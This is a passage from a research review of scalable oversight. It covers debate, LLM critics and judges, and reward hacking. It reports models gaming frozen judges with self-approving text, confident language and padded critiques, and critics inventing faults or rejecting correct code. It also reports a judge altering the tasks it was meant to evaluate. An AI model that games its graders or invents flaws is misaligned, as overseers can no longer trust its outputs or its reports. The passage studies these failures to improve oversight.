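A follow-up by Elasky and colleagues comes close to testing the role itself. They replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, which had also served as critic. In the answer-only format, the judge saw the same problem and proposed program that the critic saw when it chose its position. The model's macro-F1 was 0.80 as judge and about 0.86 as critic, the latter calculated from the error rates in the table.

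The model was therefore somewhat worse at recognising wrong programs when its job was to give the verdict. The judge's prompt was also more sceptical, and required an independent trace and a concrete failing input before any rejection. But removing the sceptical passages left the large model's score almost unchanged, at 0.79. The gap is modest and comes from one model on one task, but it suggests that the wording of an overseer's job can affect the overseer's accuracy even when the material stays the same.

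The stronger judge also gained much less from hearing a critic. Its macro-F1 was 0.805 with one advocate and 0.837 in debate, a gain of 3.3 points compared with 14.0 for the smaller judge. With the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The two judges scored almost the same in debate. Much of debate's apparent benefit in the first experiment came from how badly the smaller judge did without it.

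### People and models hearing the same debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies such as supersonic aircraft, bioprinting and quantum computers. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Other judges heard a single advocate, who defended the false statement half the time. The study had 507 human participants, about half of whom started with a false belief about the technology in general.

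People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = .028). With one advocate, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two groups started ten points apart, so their changes aren't strictly comparable. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 92 people and the one-advocate group about 80, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be chance.

Models without any instructions about what to believe started much higher.

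| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss was not (p = .068), although the model lost a significant 7.8 points after hearing one advocate.

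The title of the paper suggests that people respond to debate better than models do. The starting points make this hard to tell. Suppose that a debate corrects a share *c* of a judge's wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. If the judge's accuracy beforehand is *a*, its accuracy afterwards is

$$a(1-s) + (1-a)c.$$

With *c* at 38% and *s* at 14%, a judge who starts at 41.3% accuracy ends at about 58%, and one who starts at 85.3% ends at about 79%. These figures nearly match the results for people and for Claude Sonnet 4. The two could be equally open to correction and equally easy to mislead, and still move in opposite directions because one had far more right answers to lose. GPT-5.2 did better than these rates predict, and Gemma did much worse.

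Carro and colleagues also lowered the models' initial accuracy to the human level by telling them what to believe about each technology. Half of these beliefs were false, and accuracy before the debate fell to between 50% and 54%. At the rates above, debate should then have added about 12 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.9 points and GPT-4o gained 7.1, both significant. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gained about one point each, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 1.5.

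This is better evidence that some models are harder to correct than people, but telling a model to hold a belief is a poor substitute for the model actually holding it. The prompt instructed the judges to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction. The debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned beliefs. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when those beliefs were true and fell from 13% to 8% when they were false.

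The researchers suggest that debate works best when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. The model judges probably knew most of the relevant facts already, while the human judges mostly didn't. This explanation would also fit the 2024 results with hidden passages.

### Correct minorities on panels

Adding more judges may not dilute such errors. Carro and colleagues put three or seven judges on a panel, again with assigned beliefs, and had them discuss the case after the debate. On panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer more often than judges in a wrong minority adopted it, even though the correct judges had reported slightly more confidence. The rates were 25.8% and 17.7% on panels of three, and 16.5% and 8.6% on panels of seven.

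The pattern reversed when the judges on a panel were different models with different invented backgrounds. On these mixed panels, with seven judges, correct minorities gave way 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. The difference between the two kinds of panel was clear with seven judges, but with three it could be due to chance. Because the models and the backgrounds changed together, either could explain the difference.

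False arguments may persuade Claude Sonnet 4 better than true ones. The researchers raise another possibility, that judges with false beliefs held to them more firmly because they had been told to hold views that contradicted their own knowledge. In either case, discussion did little to help uniform panels reach the truth. Requiring those panels to agree cut their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Groups of people were most accurate without discussion. The accuracy of their individual verdicts, combined in a vote weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, and discussing the case afterwards did not raise it further.

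### Advisers who are confident and wrong

When judges hear only one side, their accuracy depends heavily on whether that side is right. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 contested claims about Covid, such as that homemade masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the advisers and debaters, and could cite both reliable and unreliable sources supplied to it. Half of the 68 human judges held mainstream views on Covid, and half were sceptical of those views.

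Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy barely changed with a single adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Many people with a single adviser did change their answers, but in both directions. They gave up a wrong answer 74.7% of the time when a correct adviser contradicted them, and a right answer 50.7% of the time when a wrong adviser did. The second figure was 60.5% for people with mainstream views. People could therefore tell good advice from bad, but only to some extent.

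Rahman and colleagues report a similar pattern in two model judges, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B. Advisers who argued for the truth raised the judges' accuracy, and confidently wrong ones sharply reduced it. Both judges were steadier in debate. Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.7% in debate but scored 19 points lower with one adviser, close to the 50% it would get by always believing the adviser. Weak advisers swayed it as much as strong ones, whereas GPT-4o did better with stronger advisers. The same weakness appeared on claims about climate change, which only models judged.

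On the Covid claims, GPT-4o and the human judges were about equally accurate after a debate, at 69.8% and 70.1%. Carro and colleagues report that humans are better at correcting mistakes, but the human judges' final judgments were not better here. GPT-4o was more accurate, at 78.5%, when it was given the background and Covid beliefs of one of the human participants and the debaters could tailor their arguments to that person.

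A judge with one adviser is in much the same position as the chatbots in Kim and Khashabi's experiment, which gave up correct answers when a user argued with them. The models here were judges both with one adviser and with two debaters, and only the material they received changed. The judging role therefore can't explain why they did so badly when a single adviser was wrong.

Most real advisers are right more than half the time, which creates a different problem. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people checked a model's answers knowing that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The model was right on 75% of the questions, which covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban.

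In the first of two studies, 192 people questioned the model before deciding. They were right 71% of the time, less often than if they had accepted every answer the model gave. Half of them also read arguments for both options, which made them less inclined to follow the model but did not improve their overall accuracy. This half did better on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

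The second study gave people much more opportunity to catch mistakes. Each of 106 freelancers read the model's reasoning on 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question searching the web. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after the search even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. They seem to have found support for some part of the model's reasoning and taken it as support for the conclusion. Accuracy was 74% for those with no further help and 73% for those who also had a list of points to check, written by the model. Ten people who searched the web without seeing the model's answer also scored 73%.

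Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Human overseers evidently have a weakness that looks much like model judges' tendency to anchor on an earlier verdict.

### Judging skill and general ability

If debate works only with capable judges, it matters whether models judge better as they become more capable. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) examined this by setting overseers against other models in four games, including debate. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges decided debates correctly more often when they were more capable, but making the debaters more capable had no effect. On the face of it, skill at judging increases with general ability.

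The questions, however, did not get harder as the judges improved. A stronger judge may have known more of the answers or read the passage better, and could have done as well without hearing any advocate. Recchia and colleagues raise the same doubt about an older experiment in which people working with a model beat both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, those people did best when they exchanged few or no messages with the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that stops working once the model knows everything they do.

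In the coding results of Elasky and colleagues, a larger judge was better at finding faults on its own but no better at reaching a correct verdict from a debate. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion one raised macro-F1 on the bare answer from 0.66 to 0.80, as one would expect if judging improves with ability. With a critic present, the same change made almost no difference (0.833 and 0.837). The larger judge had little room to improve in that setting, since both judges were already about as accurate as the critic.

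A model's ability to solve problems is an even weaker guide to how well it judges answers. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the grid puzzles, yet after a debate it misjudged only 8.3% of the answers to them. The gpt-oss-20B judge could solve 59% of its coding problems and misjudged 16.9% of the answers. The tasks differ too much to rank the two judges fairly, but a judge can clearly evaluate some answers it could not have produced, provided that someone shows it where to look.

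To separate judges' ability to use arguments from their ability to answer unaided, researchers would have to give stronger judges harder questions, so that every judge starts at chance. Any difference after the debate would then have to come from how well the judges used the arguments. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's answer before the debate, which is half of this design, but their uninstructed commercial models started at 85% to 93% accuracy.

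## Critics asked to find faults

Most of the overseers described so far went wrong by accepting too much, but a critic can also report a fault that isn't there. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models often rejected correct programs, and that some rejected far more of them when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix.

### Correct code rejected

Jin and Chen used more than 700 short Python tasks from three benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. Five models read the requirement and one of the programs and decided, without running any tests, whether the program met the requirement. The simplest prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for a short explanation. The longest asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and corrected code. The table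 gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected.

| Model | HumanEval: yes or no | HumanEval: with explanation | HumanEval: with explanation and fix | MBPP: yes or no | MBPP: with explanation | MBPP: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
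| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Every model rejected more correct code with the longest prompt than with the shortest, on QuixBugs as well. Some of these increases are uncertain because the results varied between runs. When Jin and Chen ran the longest prompt again on HumanEval while testing a remedy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 46.0% of correct code instead of 36.0%. Gemini rejected 25.0% instead of 34.1%, which eliminates its increase. The increases for GPT-4o and Llama are much too large to be explained by this variation.

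GPT-4o caught few additional bugs when it was stricter, because it had missed few to begin with. Switching from the yes-or-no prompt to the longest prompt reduced the number of buggy MBPP programs it accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

Across all models, 48% of the explanations for rejecting correct code cited a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the model had added, 13% cited a boundary error (such as "less than" where the code needed "at most"), and 12% relied on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of the rejections may be defensible, since a short requirement can allow several behaviours and the benchmark's program follows only one of them.

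The longest prompt may also have suggested that the code was faulty, because it included instructions for what to do after a "no" but not after a "yes". It also required the verdict before the explanation, so the model couldn't use its explanation to reach a better verdict.

### Whether the same models could write the code

The models were reviewers under all three prompts, so these differences aren't evidence that the role has an effect. Jin and Chen didn't ask the same models to write programs for the same requirements, so their study doesn't show whether the models misjudged requirements they could meet themselves.

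Even a crude comparison could be informative. Suppose GPT-4o wrote correct programs for 90% of the HumanEval requirements. With the shortest prompt, it rejected 26.2% of the correct programs, so on at least 16.2% of the tasks it would have rejected correct code for a requirement it could meet. With the longest prompt, the figure would be at least 63.2%.

Jin and Chen tested a remedy that comes close to supplying some of this evidence. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and some extra ones written by GPT-4o. If the original passed, and the fix either behaved identically or failed, they changed the verdict to an acceptance. GPT-4o's false alarms on HumanEval fell from 70.7% to 23.2%, while its missed faults rose from zero to 1.8%. The tests probably account for most of the drop in false alarms, since an original that passes them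 is accepted whether the fix works or not. The paper doesn't report how many fixes worked, which would show how often a reviewer that had just rejected a correct program could still write one. Writing a working fix would also be easier than writing a program from scratch, because the model would start from correct code.

### Early trained critics

Models trained as critics have invented faults from the start. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. People who saw eight of the model's criticisms found about 50% more faults than people working alone. When someone had deliberately hidden a flaw in a summary, people found it 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% of the time without them.

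The critic had to produce a criticism even when the summary was perfect. A separate score estimated whether there was anything to criticise. People chose which criticisms to keep, and the summary's author considered about the same share valid with the critic's help (71%) as without it (73%). But people made more criticisms with help, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary by these figures.

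Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It caught more bugs than experienced contractors whom OpenAI paid for the same work, but it also reported more imaginary bugs and made more trivial complaints. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

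McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to identify a given bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. A critic can therefore look thorough by saying more, which is a problem when training rewards it for persuading a judge. Contractors had inserted bugs into most of the programs used to train CriticGPT, the paper's critic model. This gave the researchers known bugs to score against, but it may also have taught the model to expect a bug in whatever it read.

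Even so, many of the critic's complaints were useful. The researchers ran it on answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique found a serious one in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of these answers. Some of this difference may come from reviewers deferring to the critique.

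### Newer critics

Newer critics still raise false alarms, though how many depends heavily on the model and what it can access. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5, given a default prompt and only the changed lines of code, found many important bugs but also raised many false alarms. Their trained reviewer, which can explore and run the code, commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent. Programmers changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. How often programmers act on comments is only a rough guide to accuracy, since they can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

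*A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports a test on 15 correct database queries. One version of DeepSeek-R1 called 47% of them defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 33% defective, and o3-mini flagged none. With so few queries, the differences between models were not statistically significant.

A critic can also reach the right verdict for an invented reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to list the problems in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The original reward depended only on the score and the reply's format, so the model could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while listing problems that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. Including its rating in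 the reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. The quality figures come from the same checking model used in the reward, so the true improvement may be smaller.

Medical evaluations raise the same concern. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and concluded that judges may misdescribe the answers they read, make up flaws or even alter the task. In their clearest example, a prototype judge based on GPT-4o was supposed to evaluate matching problems in clinical trial design, but "solved" them by changing the problems. The review doesn't estimate how often judges invent flaws, so it is better evidence that this happens than that it is common.

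### When most of the work is sound

As with Claude Code's monitor, most of a critic's flags can be false alarms when most of what it reads is sound. Suppose 5% of items are faulty, and a critic catches 90% of the faulty ones but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 items, it flags 45 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags, about 32%, are correct.

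Catching every fault would raise this share of correct flags only to 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 83%. If GPT-4o flagged programs at its HumanEval rates and 5% of them were again faulty, about 16% of its flags would be right with the yes-or-no prompt and 7% with the longest prompt. Flagging programs at random would be right 5% of the time.

Trębacz and colleagues weigh the value of a comment as

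$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}.$$

If checking a flag takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5, a critic whose flags are right 32% of the time is worth using only if finding a real fault saves at least 42 minutes on average. For a critic whose flags are right 7% of the time, finding a real fault would have to save about three and a half hours.

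### Threshold and discrimination

An instruction to look for faults could lower the threshold at which a critic flags items, make the critic worse at telling sound items from faulty ones, or both. AUROC can separate these effects when a critic gives scores. For a critic that gives only verdicts, signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, can separate them using the two error rates. Let *H* be the share of faulty items that the critic flags and *F* the share of sound items that it flags. Then

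$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve (50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28). A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means that the critic flags more readily.

The critic in the example has a *d′* of 2.56 and a *c* of 0. Suppose a new instruction makes it flag 30% of sound items. If only the threshold has moved, it should catch about 98% of the faulty ones. If it catches only 93%, its *d′* has fallen to 2.0, and the instruction has made it worse at telling faulty items from sound ones.

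Jin and Chen don't calculate *d′*, but it can be calculated from their error rates. On MBPP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a *d′* of 1.29 with both the shortest and the longest prompt, and Gemini's rises from 1.66 to 1.69, so the longest prompt seems to have moved only the threshold for these two models. Llama's *d′* falls from 1.14 to 0.89 and Mistral's from 1.34 to 1.06, although chance could explain either drop. GPT-4o missed so few bugs with the longest prompt that its *d′* can't be estimated reliably.

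*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) points out another problem with that comparison. The fix was part of the same reply as the verdict, so the change in format could have caused the effect. In the paper's own experiment, three models checked solutions to mathematics problems with the same instructions and reply format each time, and only the earlier conversation differed. In one condition, the model had already checked and repaired a different solution.

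Repairing a different item first made the models more lenient. Compared with an unrelated exchange of similar length, the earlier repair lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of model and wording. The threshold moved in every combination, but *d′* showed no statistically significant change in any. The test for *d′* was only half as sensitive, so it could have missed a small change. Repairing one item and then judging another evidently has a different effect from being asked to repair the item under review.

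Trębacz and colleagues also found that their reviewer caught more real bugs but raised more false alarms when told to share as many findings as possible. When told to report only critical findings it was certain of, it caught fewer bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Better tools and training reduced both missed bugs and false alarms.

Telling a reviewer how bad each kind of mistake is may change its probability estimates as well as its threshold for rejecting. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, had four reviewers, including GPT-5.5, estimate the probability that a code change would fail its tests and then accept or reject it. The reviewer should reject at a probability of 50% or more when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and at 1/11 (about 9%) or more when accepting a bad change is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one. The estimate should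 be the same in both cases, because the code is the same.

The estimates moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Most of this was ordinary variation between runs, but for three of the four reviewers the movement exceeded that variation by 4 to 7 points. The estimates also became slightly less accurate. Mistral's model sometimes repeated the threshold as its estimate. In one set of 80 cases, it did this 37 times when the prompt stated the threshold and never when the prompt didn't. Kudum and colleagues suggest asking for the probability without mentioning costs and letting ordinary code apply the threshold. This reduced losses for all four reviewers under the 10-to-1 rule, though none did better than rejecting everything.

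Cacioli (2026) found in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that changing a model's temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its output, changed both its discrimination and its threshold on factual questions.

An instruction to find faults can change how well a critic tells faulty items from sound ones, or how readily it reports a fault. To separate these effects, researchers need to test the critic with and without the instruction on both kinds of item, changing nothing else in the prompt. A single pair of error rates gives *d′*, a measure of how well the critic tells the items apart, only if its suspicion is normally distributed with equal variance for sound and faulty items. Asking for graded scores and comparing AUROC avoids this assumption. Repeated runs would show how much of any change is noise.

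They would also need to check whether the critic named the right fault, because all these measures count any flag on a faulty item as a success. When GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy HumanEval programs in Jin and Chen's test, its explanation matched the recorded type of bug only 59% of the time.

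## Training a model against a fixed judge

In most of these tests, nobody had adapted the answers to the weaknesses of the critics and judges reading them, but training can do this. When a judge's scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes many answers, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge overrates some kind of wrong answer, the model learns to write it more often. Learning to score well with a grader without doing the task better is called reward hacking.

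A frozen judge makes the cause of any decline easy to identify. If its weights and prompt never change, its error rate *g* on each type of answer can't change either, provided that the types are narrow enough. Only the shares *q* can change. If *q′* is the share of each type late in training, the accounting identity reduces to

$$\sum_i q'_i g_i - \sum_i q_i g_i = \sum_i (q'_i - q_i)\, g_i,$$

which is all exposure. The judge gets worse because it receives different answers.

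### Rising reward and falling accuracy

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in a competition for American school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model with frozen weights. It read each problem and the trained model's visible solution, and decided whether the final answer was correct. It judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement. The judge model got about 66% of the problems right when it solved them itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

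To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{AR - MF}{\sqrt{(A+M)(A+F)(R+M)(R+F)}}.$$

Here *A* counts the correct answers the judge accepts, *R* the wrong answers it rejects, *M* its missed faults and *F* its false alarms. A value of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

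Suppose a model gives 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 54 of the correct ones and 12 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.62. After more training, the model still gives 60 correct answers, but the judge now accepts 58 of them and 32 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.66 to 0.90 and the MCC falls to 0.27, although the model is no better at mathematics.

In the real baseline run, the reward kept rising and the MCC fell steadily, while accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of 72.6% and then declined. Improvement in the model could explain why the judge got worse, since a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes and those that remain may be harder to spot, but it can't explain why the model began to get more answers wrong.

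The solutions had changed in ways that suited the judge. They relied on shortcuts and authoritative language, and many contained passages written as if the judge or a critic were approving the work. About 90% of solutions had such passages when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was fixed, so the changes in the solutions must have caused this.

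In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The trained model assumed that letter 9 was still to come and that the secretary would type it first. Any subset of the first seven letters could then remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. The correct count is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may type some older letters before it arrives. The solution included repeated claims that its logic was sound, and the judge accepted it after retracing the steps.

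The model also applied what it learned about the judge to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues used correct answers as the reward instead, the reward on training problems rose well above the reward on new ones. The gap was much smaller with the judge. They suggest that a judge's flaws are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, learning to fool the judge on a few problems could affect the model's behaviour on many others.

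### Judges of different strength

Experiments with smaller models measure directly the faults that judges miss. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school-level word problems, using frozen judges that saw the solution but no reference answer. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters and solved 33% of new problems before this training.

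| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |

Within each family, the larger judge missed fewer faults throughout, but even the best judge's miss rate almost tripled. When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy barely improved, but it didn't fall steeply either. The judges therefore explain the steep falls in accuracy but not the lack of improvement.

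The model could fool these judges without strange tricks. In one accepted solution, the larger of the two trained models got every step right except the last, where it added the 5, 8 and 28 pictures drawn by three children and got 31 instead of 41.

A judge's error rate before training doesn't fully predict which flaw a model will exploit, because a model can't exploit a flaw that its answers never trigger. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a model already produced each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. The largest product identified the first flaw exploited in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's error rate alone identified it in six. This product is *qg* in the accounting identity for that kind of answer.

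### Training a critic alongside the solver

Kenton and colleagues' remedy was debate. They trained the same model as both solver and critic. The critic wrote a critique of the solution, and the judge read both before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that only the solver's first answer would be kept in actual use. The critic is there to make the reward more accurate.

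With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of declining. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on verified answers. Debate therefore closed

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. The gain of two points is small, and the figure for verified answers comes from a single run. The stability is probably worth more. On a task without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so comparing the peaks flatters the baseline.

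Some of the stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players balanced, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The three baseline runs differed only in random seed, so they don't show how long the judge would have held up at the lower rate.

A test with a weaker judge gives some evidence that the arguments themselves help. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the baseline model exploited the judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, bringing accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic. Slower training could also explain this result, since the extra turn left a smaller share of each batch for training the first solution.

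This critic lost reward whenever it helped a correct solution win, unlike the critics in the untrained debates of Elasky and colleagues. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and a critic instructed to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way, so the reward mattered more than the instructions in both cases.

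### Winning by length

Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that in preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer, it won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The judge favoured long text, as many judges do. When length has little to do with quality, this preference causes a limited number of errors. Training against the judge causes far more, because the critic learns to write long replies every time.

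Stronger judges reduce the problem without removing it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests judges for length bias by adding harmless padding to answers. The bias score was 0.547 for a small Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. No model was training against these judges, and a model in training can exploit even a small bias.

Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. Training went similarly with all three limits. The critic could still be useful within these limits. In one late debate, it pointed out in a few sentences that a solution's minimum relied on a value that the variables could never reach, and the judge correctly rejected the answer. The critic also used capital letters, announced catastrophic flaws and quibbled over the wording of problems.

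The word limit that prevents padding also blocks some good arguments, because a critic may be unable to explain a subtle error in 100 words clearly enough for a weak judge to follow. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues was less reassuring. Kenton and colleagues report that it had a similar design and that the solver's accuracy rose, but that critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Such objections mainly make the judge reject correct solutions, whereas the baseline solver made it miss faults. The solver can still become more accurate under a judge that is far too strict. If the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn more reward on average.

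Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference in results to the problems each study used. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of the problems in their study, so they restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The two studies also used different models, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. At a minimum, adding an opponent doesn't reliably protect a judge, because the opponent is also learning what the judge will accept.

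### Tasks without checkable answers

Researchers can check a judge's scores against correct answers in mathematics, but not for essays or advice. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, therefore used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some gave a score immediately, while others learned from the large judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. These small judges then supplied the reward for training three other small models on general requests.

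Models trained against judges that didn't reason earned almost perfect scores from those judges, while the gold-standard judge rated them lower and lower. Larger judges only delayed this. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard scores rose too, which looked like real improvement.

Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of these models, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it consistently used the same strategy to get high scores from the judge. When one user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits worth changing, the model didn't write one, but the gold-standard judge still gave its answer 9 out of 9. The strategy kept working even after that judge's instructions were rewritten to target it.

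The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is a judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public test that compares each model's answers with those of a reference model. The trained Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on hard prompts, but another version, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2%, close to o3's 86.8%. So a model with 8 billion parameters found answers that much stronger judges greatly overrated. The other two base models didn't reach these scores, and all the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be less vulnerable.

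Testing the small judges on stored answers would not have predicted any of this. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 0.88 for agreement with the gold standard, where 1 is perfect, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 0.86, but the two had very different effects in training.

The rise in gold-standard scores seems to have depended on the small judges learning from the large judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without it, the scores no longer rose. One plausible explanation is that the small judges had copied the large judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so the same answers fooled both. The result with GPT-4.1 suggests that many models share some of these blind spots.

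### Human raters and models trained on approval

This can happen even when the grader isn't a language model. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find that source's flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. Kenton and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who showed that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but wrong answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that such training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and on one benchmark also increased all four kinds of misleading language the paper measured.

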